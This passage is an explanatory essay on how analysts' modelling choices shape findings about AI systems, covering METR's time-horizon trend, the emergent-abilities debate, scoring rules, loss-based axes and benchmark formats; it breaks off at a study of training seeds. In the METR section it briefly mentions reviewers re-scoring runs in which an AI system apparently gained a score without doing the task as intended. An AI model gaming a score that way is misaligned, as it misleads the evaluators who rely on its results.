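# How Modeling Assumptions Can Create Findings About AI Systems

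## How an analyst's choices enter a finding about an AI system

Testing a language model, the kind of AI system that writes text and code, produces raw outputs such as answers, program files, and logs of failed attempts. Analysts compute most of the findings that reach newspapers and policy papers from many such outputs, usually by fitting an equation, called a statistical model, to the results. Examples include scaling laws, which relate a language model's error to its size and training; claims about emergent abilities, which seem to appear without warning once language models are large enough; and time horizons, which express an AI system's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete.

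Computing a finding about an AI system involves choices, most of which have more than one defensible answer. Many of these choices make little difference, but others create, enlarge or hide the result. An artifact of the fit is a reported result that comes from the analyst's scoring, formula or fitting method rather than from the system under study.

### From raw outputs to a headline

In March 2025 METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, reported that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. To measure this, METR gave AI systems 170 tasks that take a skilled person from one second to 30 hours (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). One task is to pick a shell script out of four file names (three seconds for a person), and another is to speed up trading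 software (eight hours).

The analysts then had to score the attempts. Many tasks have a natural pass or fail result. Others return a score on a continuous scale, and for those the team set a threshold meant to represent human performance and counted everything below it as failure. For seven machine-learning research tasks, the threshold was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. The team recorded an attempt that just missed the threshold as zero, the same as an attempt that produced nothing. Scoring also involves human judgement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that reviewers look at runs in which the AI system may have gained the score without doing the task as intended, and re-score some of them.

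The team next averaged each AI system's attempts at each task, about eight of them, into a success rate. Tasks come in families of similar tasks, so the team weighted each task by one over the square root of its family's size. In a family of sixteen, each task counts for a quarter, and the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Another analyst might count the family as sixteen tasks, or as one. METR found in a 2026 research note that dropping the weighting changed the time horizons by less than 10%, so this choice is fairly harmless.

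The analysts then fitted a curve for each AI system, relating its chance of success on a task to the time a skilled person needs for that task. The system's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The analysts could have chosen another threshold, and at 80% the horizons were four to six times shorter.

Finally, they plotted the horizons against the AI systems' release dates, drew a trend line and extended it to tasks that take a person a month of working time (167 hours). Their central estimate for reaching that point was mid-2029. When they used only the 2024 and 2025 trend, which rested on just seven AI systems, they put half of the probability in late 2026 and 2027. Statisticians use the term "specification" for one complete set of choices about the data included, the weights, the type of equation and the fitting method. The seven-month headline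 figure comes from one of many specifications that the team could have defended.

### What the number is meant to measure

An analysis's estimand is the quantity it is meant to measure, as distinct from the number it produces. Suppose a language model answers 80 of 100 chemistry questions correctly. If the estimand is its accuracy on those 100 questions, and it gives the same answers every time, the 80% figure has no uncertainty. If the estimand is its accuracy on chemistry questions of that sort in general, the 100 questions are a sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, calls these two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The same data can show a clear difference between two language models in benchmark accuracy without establishing whether they differ in generalized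 accuracy.

An analyst's choice of task mix can reverse a ranking. Say system A solves 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and system B solves 70% and 60%. On a test with four easy tasks for every hard one, A leads 78% to 68%. On an even mix, B leads 65% to 60%. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) argues that the same runs support several estimands, among them success on the observed mix of tasks, success on some other stated mix, and usefulness after costs, and that an ordering under one should not be presented as an ordering under the others.

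Time horizons also have an estimand, the true quantity that a fitted curve is meant to estimate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) define it without mentioning any particular curve. They consider all tasks of a stated kind and assume that an AI system's true chance of success falls as the time a human needs for the task rises. The 50% horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. METR's fitted curve is one way to estimate this horizon, and a more flexible curve is another. Because the definition doesn't depend on METR's curve, researchers can ask whether that curve's estimate is wrong and whether a different curve does better.

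### Curves and the axes that straighten them

A functional form is the type of equation an analyst fits. The most common form in work on scaling is the power law, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor. For example, if an error is 100 divided by the square root of the computation used, each hundredfold increase in computation cuts the error tenfold, from 100 at 1 unit of computation to 10 at 100 units and 1 at 10,000 units.

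A power law becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, meaning that each equal step multiplies the value by ten. An exponential, which multiplies by a fixed factor in each unit of time, becomes straight when only the vertical axis is logarithmic, as in METR's plot of horizons against release dates. Straight lines are easy to extend by eye, which is part of the danger. If the error in the example included a constant 1 that more computation could not reduce, the errors at 1 and 100 units would be 101 and 11 instead of 100 and 10, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide. At a million units, the error would be 1.1 instead of 0.1.

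The curve METR fits to success rates is a logistic curve, an S-shape that runs between 0 and 1. In symbols,

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t the human time of the task, h the 50% time horizon and β a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 60 minutes and β at 1, the chance of success is 80% on a 15-minute task, 50% on an hour-long one and 20% on a four-hour one. With β at one half the 50% horizon stays where it was, but the task length for 80% success drops to under four minutes.

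### Three values and two formulas

Suppose an analyst measures a quantity at times 0, 1 and 2 and gets 1, 2 and 4. The exponential 2^t and the quadratic 1 + 0.5t + 0.5t² both fit these values exactly, but at time 10 the exponential gives 1,024 and the quadratic gives 56.

A quantity is identified if enough data of the given kind would fix its value under the stated assumptions. An analyst who assumes exponential growth can calculate the value at time 10 from two of the three measurements. An analyst who assumes a quadratic needs all three and gets a different value. Without any assumption about the functional form, the value at time 10 is not identified and could be anything. The product t(t − 1)(t − 2) is zero at times 0, 1 and 2, so an analyst can add any multiple of it to either formula without changing the fit, and adding it once changes the value at time 10 by 720. Repeating the measurements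 at the same three times would therefore never identify the value. A measurement at time 3 would at least distinguish the two formulas, since the exponential gives 8 there and the quadratic gives 7.

Cross-validation helps with some of this. The analyst leaves out part of the data, fits the rest and checks how well the fit predicts the part left out. If the value at time 2 is left out, a straight line through the other two points predicts 3, while an exponential predicts the correct value, 4, so the analyst can reject the straight line. The quadratic can't be tested this way, because two points don't determine its three coefficients. Real data has enough points to compare such forms, but only within the range of the data. METR cross-validated its curves by leaving out one whole family of tasks at a time, since tasks in the same family are so alike that leaving out a single one would be too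 easy a test. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours, so this gives no direct evidence about longer ones.

The bootstrap is the standard way to put an uncertainty range on a fitted number. The analyst draws a new data set at random from the old one, so that some observations repeat and others are left out, then refits the same statistical model. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the refitted numbers gives the bootstrap interval. For an AI system that passed six of ten attempts, the 95% bootstrap interval for the pass rate runs from about 30% to 90%.

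Suppose 1, 2 and 4 are averages of slightly noisy measurements, and the analyst bootstraps the exponential. The refits might give growth factors between 1.95 and 2.05 per unit of time. Raised to the tenth power, these put the forecast between about 795 and 1,311. This range is wide, but an exponential would need a growth factor of about 1.5 to reach 56, and no resample of these data would come close to that. An analyst who had picked the quadratic would get an interval around 56, with 1,024 far outside it. Each interval measures how much the forecast would change if the measurements were slightly different, assuming the formula is right. Neither accounts for the chance that the formula is wrong, and more measurements at times 0, 1 and 2 would only narrow both.

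Even a correct formula can leave the forecast uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) constructed artificial scaling data and found two power-law fits with the same functional form but different coefficients, both within 1% of the lowest possible fitting error. At 300 times the training range, their estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss, the usual measure of a language model's prediction error, differ 74.6-fold.

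METR computes its intervals with a bootstrap, which resamples task families, tasks and attempts. The shape of the curve and the human times stay fixed, although many of those times are rough estimates. When METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve, the results mostly stayed inside the published intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction. This supports the estimates, but the bootstrap didn't guarantee it, so METR had to check separately.

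### Choices made in good faith

An analyst has usually seen the data before picking a formula, and this can affect the result. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for decisions such as whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude, and which measures to combine. They simulated experiments with no real effect, using a standard test that should give a false positive 5% of the time. Choosing between two outcome measures or their average raised the rate to 9.5%. When the simulated researcher could also add ten observations per group after a non-significant result, control for gender, and drop one of three experimental conditions, the rate reached 61%. To illustrate the problem, they ran a real experiment with 20 students and obtained a statistically significant finding that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four"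 by the Beatles had made people almost a year and a half younger.

Simmons and his co-authors blamed honest uncertainty about the best choice, together with the wish for a result, rather than cheating. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, went further and argued that the problem remains for a researcher who runs only one analysis, if different data would have led that researcher to choose a different one.

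Choosing a test after looking at the data can produce false findings as often as running every test and reporting the significant results, whatever the analyst intends. Suppose an effect might appear in either of two independent groups but exists in neither. One analyst tests both groups and reports whichever is significant. Another plots the data, sees a larger difference in one group, thinks of a sensible reason for it and tests only that group. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the first analyst reports a false finding in 9.75% of data sets (1 − 0.95²). The second reports one in exactly the same data sets, because if either group would give a significant result, the group with the larger difference would.

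Findings about AI systems often rest on a fitted curve rather than a significance test, but the analyst's choices can still depend on the data. An analyst who sees that the smallest training runs fall off the curve may drop them for the good reason that very small language models behave oddly, but would have kept them if they had fit. Readers often cannot tell where an analyst made such choices. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that 28 described how they fitted their curves and 19 came with analysis code.

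### What a reanalysis can find

A finding may hold when someone repeats the analysis with a different specification. Kwa and colleagues recomputed their trend using 80% horizons instead of 50% horizons. Every horizon was shorter, but the doubling time only changed from 207 days to 204, so the finding about the pace of growth did not depend on the choice of 50%.

In other cases, an analyst's choice changes the size of a finding but not its direction. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons. They still grew steeply, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and accepts that this slightly changed the quantity being estimated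 as well as the estimate.

Sometimes the data are not enough to determine whether a claim is true. This applies to the value at time 10 in the example above and to the exact horizon of a very capable AI system. Since May 2026, METR has marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The fitted curve still gives a number for such a system, but so few tasks are near that length that the number depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape. The same problem arises when a result appears under one reasonable specification and vanishes under another, and the data favour neither. In all these cases, the original claim may well be true.

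The choice of tasks can affect some of a study's claims more than others. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of their trend than in the time horizon of any particular AI system, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks raises or lowers all the horizons together but changes the slope little.

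## How a scoring rule can turn steady improvement into a sudden jump

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered dozens of cases in which small language models did no better than guessing at a task while larger ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They measured size by the amount of computation used in training or by the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

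"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers among its cases. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training computation grew by several factors of ten, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed the same rise at 68 billion. Another case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that its design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without any major change of design.

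According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), many people took such results as evidence that nobody can forecast what larger language models will do. The safety concern was that a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

Wei and colleagues acknowledged that some of their tasks gave credit only for a completely correct answer, a rule known as exact match, and that this could hide gradual gains. They looked more closely at six tasks and found that the language models' loss was already falling at sizes where their scores were flat. The falling loss was a sign of improvement before the jump, but it gave no simple way to predict when the jump would come.

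### Ten tokens, all of them right

A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this weakness into a general objection. Language models write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the language model gave to the correct one, so a language model with an average loss of 0.1 gives the correct token a probability of about exp(−0.1), or 90%. Schaeffer and his co-authors assumed for illustration that this loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

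p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

where p is the chance of getting one token right, c is a constant and α is a negative number. Nothing in this formula jumps. Now suppose that the answer has L tokens and that the scoring rule requires all of them to be right. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is about p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L.

For an answer of ten tokens the numbers come out as follows.

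| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right | Chance that a 20-item test gives a score of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 | 98% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.028 | 56% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.02% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 | practically none |

The number of wrong tokens falls from five to three to one, while exact match barely changes at first and then rises steeply. One extra percentage point of token accuracy adds about 0.02 points to exact match when token accuracy is near 50%, and about nine points when it is near 99%.

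The same thing happens when scores are plotted against model size, as in the published plots. Suppose a language model's loss per token halves each time the model becomes ten times larger, going from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Exact match on ten-token answers then rises from 0.03% to 1.8%, 14%, 37% and 61%. On a linear vertical axis, the first two values look like zero. But the first step is a 55-fold improvement, proportionally far larger than any later one, and it would be the steepest part of the curve on a logarithmic vertical axis.

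Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump without multiplying any probabilities. They usually give one point if the language model assigns the highest probability to the correct option, and zero otherwise. Suppose that on a question with two options, the probability of the correct one rises from 0.40 to 0.45, 0.49 and 0.51 as models get larger. The scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct one, falls from 0.36 to 0.30, 0.26 and 0.24. The average score on a whole test jumps only if the probabilities for many questions cross 0.5 at about the same model size.

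### What the independence assumption hides

In a footnote, Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is untrue, but defend it by saying that the resulting curves resemble the published ones. They also assume that every token is equally hard, which they call empirically false. These assumptions matter because average token accuracy alone does little to determine exact match. Suppose a language model gets either all ten digits of a sum right or all ten wrong. If it gets 70% of the sums right, its token accuracy and exact match are both 0.7, whereas p^L gives 0.028. For such a model, exact match would rise only as fast as token accuracy, so the scoring rule could not produce a jump.

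Real errors do cluster to some extent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance of having made no mistakes would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns. To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, and the models then made more errors of their own. Accuracy also declined somewhat over a long record with no errors in it. Models that reason at length before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes.

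These two effects distort p^L in opposite directions. After the first mistake, exact match is already lost, so later mistakes lower the average accuracy per step but not the chance of a perfect run. Raising that average to the power L therefore predicts too low a score. Using the accuracy on the first step instead predicts too high a score, because it ignores the decline in accuracy over a long record.

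Another problem is that tokens are not equally hard. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that only 5% to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context, and that these account for most of the risk of error. If a 100-token answer has ten hard tokens, each with a 90% chance of being right, and the rest are always right, token accuracy is 99% and exact match is 35%, close to what p^L predicts. But if a 1,000-token answer had only 15 hard tokens, exact match would be 21%, while an analyst who applied the 99% from the shorter answers would predict 0.004%. Arbuzov and colleagues based this account on other researchers' results and have not fitted it to a benchmark, so it is better evidence that the exponent L may be wrong than of what should replace it.

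A direct test with more recent systems supports the same conclusion. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 about 200,000 prompts covering eight repetitive tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a list. The independent-error formula did not fit the results well. They proposed instead that small errors build up as the language model processes the context, and that a wrong token appears when the largest accumulated error crosses a threshold. Their formula has two fitted numbers, a noise rate and the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. It closely matched the results on most of the tasks but failed completely in one example.

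Schaeffer's objection doesn't depend on p^L being exact. With two error directions, Raju and Netrapalli's formula for a task of length c reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)), where r is the noise rate. At length ten, cutting the noise rate from 0.1 to 0.01 and then to 0.001 raises accuracy from 10% to 63% and then to more than 99.9%. Steady proportional cuts in noise still produce a steep rise in the all-or-nothing score. The objection fails only where errors cluster so strongly that an answer tends to be entirely right or entirely wrong.

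### Tests too small to register success

An all-or-nothing score also makes small abilities hard to measure. A test of 20 items can only return multiples of 5%. At a per-token accuracy of p = 0.7, a language model's true rate of fully correct ten-token answers is 2.8%, but it would score zero on such a test about 56% of the time. A plot would then show it as having no ability. If a model scores zero on 20 items, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, since a model with that rate would score zero about one time in twenty.

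Using more items solves this problem, but the number needed grows quickly as the success rate shrinks. An analyst needs about 105 items at p = 0.7 and about 3,070 at p = 0.5 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Under a score that counts wrong tokens, every item gives some information at both levels, and a few dozen items would be plenty to tell the two levels apart. One of the six tasks that Wei and colleagues examined closely had just 32 questions, so a single answer moved the score by about three percentage points.

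Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured low success rates without writing more questions. Their method, PassUntil, has a language model answer the same question repeatedly until it has passed a fixed number of times, usually one or two, with attempts capped at about 100,000. The estimated success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts. They found success rates of around one in 100,000 in small models that an ordinary test would have scored at zero, and the rates rose steadily with model size. A published curve can therefore look flat because the test can't detect low success rates.

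Large gaps in size between the language models tested can also make steady improvement look sudden. The GPT-3 family has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and PaLM comes in only three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. In the example where the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size, an analyst who tested only the second and fourth language models would find scores of 1.8% and 37%, and could easily call the difference a jump.

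### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family, in the four sizes then publicly available: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Given two worked examples, the models had to multiply two two-digit numbers or add two four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, exact match stayed low and then jumped as the models grew. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the answer. Under p^L this distance should be roughly L(1 − p), which has no sharp bend, and the results did improve gradually. Because the outputs hadn't changed, the difference between the two curves came entirely from the scoring rule.

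They then kept exact match and generated more test items. All four language models scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers became longer, as p^L predicts. This is good evidence that the smaller models had seemed unable to do arithmetic partly because the test had too few items. It is weaker evidence that accuracy improves smoothly with model size, because there are only four models and the largest is 26 times the size of the next, so the curve could bend between them.

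The second test covered BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. Schaeffer and colleagues scored emergence by dividing the range of a model family's results by the typical change from one model size to the next. Results of 1, 2, 3 and 40 give a score of 39, while a steady climb of 1, 14, 27 and 40 gives 3. High scores appeared under at most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Wei's hand-compiled list contained emergent abilities under only four metrics, with exact match and the multiple-choice grade accounting for more than 92% of them.

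That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because if most of the tasks use one of those two metrics, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues made a better comparison with LaMDA, whose outputs were public, by keeping the tasks the same and changing only the metric. They took tasks on which LaMDA jumped under the multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

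BIG-Bench also gives analysts many chances to find a false jump. With 220 tasks, some 40 metrics for each and about ten families of language models, an analyst could inspect up to 88,000 combinations. If noise produced a convincing jump in one of every thousand, there would be 88 to report. Simmons and colleagues' flexible experimenter has the same problem on a much smaller scale. Nobody has shown, however, how many of the published jumps arose this way.

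For the third test, the researchers tried to create jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and rebuild it, and the average error of the rebuilt pictures fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they defined a new score, the share of pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff. For certain cutoffs, this share stayed near zero and then rose abruptly. With networks that recognise handwritten characters, they gave credit only when the network classified every image in a group correctly. Accuracy on single images had improved gradually with size, but the group score looked like an emergent ability.

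The image experiments show the mechanism most clearly, because the experimenters knew that the underlying improvement was gradual before they applied the sharper score. They are also the least informative about language models, because showing that a cutoff can create a jump in an autoencoder's score doesn't establish what caused the jump on Word in Context.

The two papers disagree about scores that give partial credit. Wei and colleagues rescored three text-producing tasks with every metric that BIG-Bench provides, including several that reward partly correct answers. They still saw jumps and concluded that exact-match scoring did not fully explain them. Schaeffer and colleagues reply in an appendix that two of these metrics, BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, are themselves sharp. BLEU compares runs of one to four words and multiplies the results, so a correct three-word answer can score zero because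 it contains no run of four. A metric can therefore give partial credit without being gradual. The reply weakens Wei and colleagues' check but doesn't refute it, since they also used BLEURT, which the appendix leaves out.

### How far the conclusion reaches

The evidence shows that a scoring rule can turn gradual improvement into a sudden jump, and that this happened in the arithmetic and LaMDA cases. Scoring rules may not have caused all the other reported jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues could not query several of the language models involved, including PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla.

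The paper's May 2023 preprint described the choice of metric as "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The version for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, changed this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and added that some abilities might genuinely appear abruptly. Both versions warn readers not to conclude that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

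The public account was bolder. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news item from the university where the three worked, quoted Schaeffer as saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. It also told readers not to worry about stumbling onto human-level AI, because people should be able to see it coming. The paper later won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, as AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024) reports. But the experiments don't support the news item's reassurance. They show that some measure of performance improves gradually, but to foresee an ability, somebody has to know which measure to watch and how to turn it into a forecast of that ability.

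### When only a complete answer counts

For many uses, exact match is the proper metric, and calling it distorting assumes otherwise. If a bank customer enters one wrong digit in a ten-digit account number, the payment does not reach the intended account. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, gives the example of someone who asks for 15 + 23 and wants only 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would reveal little about whether the language model can add.

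Exact match and edit distance have different estimands. Exact match measures how often a language model adds correctly, while edit distance measures how badly its answers miss. Edit distance is therefore not a more accurate measure of the same thing, and a smooth change in it isn't evidence against a sharp rise in the number of correct answers. Hu and colleagues reject the change of metric for this reason, although they accept the point about test size. If one language model completes 3% of a user's jobs and the next completes 90%, the change in usefulness is real even if token accuracy improved smoothly.

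*Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) makes the same case with an analogy. As an athlete trains, the height of their jump grows steadily, but their chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle goes from almost zero to almost certain within a short stretch of training. In a hurdle race, what matters is whether the athlete clears the hurdle. Real tasks, especially those that require reasoning, often resemble a row of hurdles because a mistake in one step can make all the later steps wrong. The requirement in p^L that every step be correct is then part of the task, and an analyst who scores the steps separately removes the difficulty that made the task worth testing.

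This also applies to dangerous abilities. If an attack needs ten steps, a defender needs to know the chance that all ten succeed. For a new kind of task, nobody may know the steps beforehand, so it may be impossible to track the success rate per step, p, or raise it to the number of steps, L. The Windows on Theory post concludes that even a perfect forecast of a language model's loss might not reveal which tasks it will solve that a system trained with a tenth of the computation could not.

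This reply refutes the claim that a sharp rise under exact match is unreal. It does less to support the other half of the original definition, that emergent abilities are unpredictable. In the example of the halving loss, the two smallest language models score 0.03% and 1.8% on exact match, and an analyst who drew a straight line through those scores would expect slow progress. An analyst who knew that their losses were 0.8 and 0.4, and that answers had ten tokens, could halve the loss twice more and predict the steep rise to 37% for a language model a hundred times larger than the second.

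Wei agrees that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict the sharp one, but wrote in 2023 that he had seen no substantial evidence that any could. Hu and colleagues provided some evidence that year. They assumed that the loss on each token falls as a power law, derived the same formula for the success rate as Schaeffer and colleagues, and fitted it to language models with 30 million or more parameters. Before training a model with 2.4 billion parameters, they predicted its performance on a set of programming problems to within 0.05%. However, the series already included a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so they were extrapolating to less than twice that size. Their method also doesn't yet work for multiple-choice tests, where guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time and obscures the small gains of weaker models.

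The formula failed on some of their tasks too, where performance accelerated more than the formula allows, even under their fine-grained measurement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review of research on the inner workings of AI systems, attributes some, but not all, of the reported jumps to the choice of metric, since researchers have also observed sharp transitions under continuous metrics.

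## Jumps that remain when the scoring rule is changed

Some jumps remain after an analyst replaces an all-or-nothing score with a gradual one. How sharp they look and where they fall also depend on what the horizontal axis measures, usually the size of the language model or the computation used to train it, and on the number of training runs behind each point, which is usually one.

### Loss on the horizontal axis

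Size is a poor guide to how much a language model has learned, because developers train models of the same size on very different amounts of text. LLaMA-13B took less computation to train than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but beats it on MMLU, a test of about 14,000 four-option exam questions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) therefore plots ability against pretraining loss, a model's average prediction error on the general text it first learns from.

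Researchers trained three language models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. About every 43 billion tokens they saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, and tested it on twelve tasks. When they plotted scores against loss, the checkpoints of all three sizes fell on a single curve for each task, so loss predicted the score and knowing the model's size didn't improve the prediction. When they plotted the same scores against computation, the three sizes followed separate curves on most tasks.

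Scores improved steadily from the start on eight of the tasks, including trivia and reading comprehension. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then climbed. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option stayed flat and then turned upward, as accuracy did. The Brier score, here the sum of the squared errors on all four options, was already improving before the threshold. They argue that this early improvement isn't learning. A language model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5 on four-option questions, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither uses any information from the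 questions. Only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing, and on both exams the score fell below 0.75 only after the threshold.

They raise the same objection to the LaMDA jumps that disappeared under the Brier score in the 2023 "mirage" paper. Judging from the size of the published scores, they suspect that the paper divided each score by the number of options. In that case, only the largest LaMDA beat random guessing on the four tasks shown, and the smooth curves mostly show smaller models becoming less confident in their wrong answers. The division is a guess, and a falling Brier score might still be a useful early warning. But the objection weakens the claim that the ability itself had been growing all along.

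For the two mathematics tests Du and colleagues used only exact match. The multiplication of per-token probabilities could therefore still account for those thresholds.

### Moving a threshold and explaining it

Plotting scores against loss instead of model size moves the jump but does little to explain it. For a fixed amount of training text, loss falls with size as a power law plus a constant. Suppose the loss is 1.5 + 1.4 × N^(−0.3), where N is the number of parameters in billions. A threshold at a loss of 2.2 then corresponds to 10 billion parameters. If more training text lowered every loss by 0.1, the threshold would move to about 6.5 billion. This explains why jumps come at different sizes in different model families, and why some small, well-trained language models have abilities once thought to need a very large one. It doesn't explain why scores start to move at a loss of 2.2 rather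 than 2.5. A smooth change of axis can stretch or squeeze a curve, but it can't turn a flat section followed by a rise into a steady climb.

Du and colleagues in fact keep the old definition of emergence and only replace size with loss.

A language model's loss depends on its training text and on how the developer splits text into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 in one family is not comparable with 2.2 in another. Analysts can avoid this problem by measuring every model's loss on one shared text, but their choice of text can change the result. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared language models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test, the two groups followed the same curve when the analysts measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on a collection of computer code instead, training on C4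 looked much better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same change of text reversed which training collection looked better.

*Small-Scale Experiments*, an August 2026 overview, states that loss can serve as the axis as long as the pretraining data stay the same, because loss then corresponds to ability. Du and colleagues kept the data the same in their own runs, but most comparisons between published language models involve different pretraining data.

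### Knowing the answer and knowing the format

The MMLU jump survives a change of metric, but changing the question format can remove much of it. In the standard format, a language model is given four lettered options and must reply with a letter. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, also tested a format without letters, where the model's answer is the option whose text it assigns the highest probability. After 210 billion tokens of training, their 7-billion-parameter models averaged 25.9% on the lettered format, barely above chance, and 37.5% on the format without letters, where scores had risen steadily through training. When they trained a larger model for longer, its score on the lettered format jumped suddenly at around 800 billion tokens, and so did the probability it assigned to the correct answer.

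The continuous metric couldn't smooth this jump because it measures the probability of an answer letter. A language model that has learned some of the facts, but not the convention of answering with A, B, C or D, gets no credit under either score. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked individual facts through one language model's training and found a similar order. The model could typically use a fact to complete a sentence by 70,000 steps, to answer an open question by 85,000 and to answer a multiple-choice question by 99,000.

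Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that the jumps on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice test, persisted under a probability score. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a particular kind of task, also moved the threshold for the jumps on MMLU and GSM8K toward weaker language models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. By extrapolating that shift back to almost no data, they could sometimes predict a jump from language models trained with a quarter of the computation it required.

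In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) gave 56 language models the same fine-tuning for each test. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. Many older models that had scored at chance then scored well above it, and the jump in scores with increasing computation faded gradually as the amount of such fine-tuning grew. Before the fine-tuning, models from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU than older models trained with equal computation, but afterwards the gap vanished. The original plot of scores against computation had therefore mixed models with very different amounts of practice at this kind of test.

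So the MMLU jump is a real change in performance on MMLU as it is usually given, but it is poor evidence that models gain knowledge of law or chemistry all at once.

### Many runs at each size

Training a language model uses random numbers, generated from a starting value called a seed, to set the initial parameters and often the order of the training text. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of changing only the seed. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each network size, and tested them on 40-digit sums.

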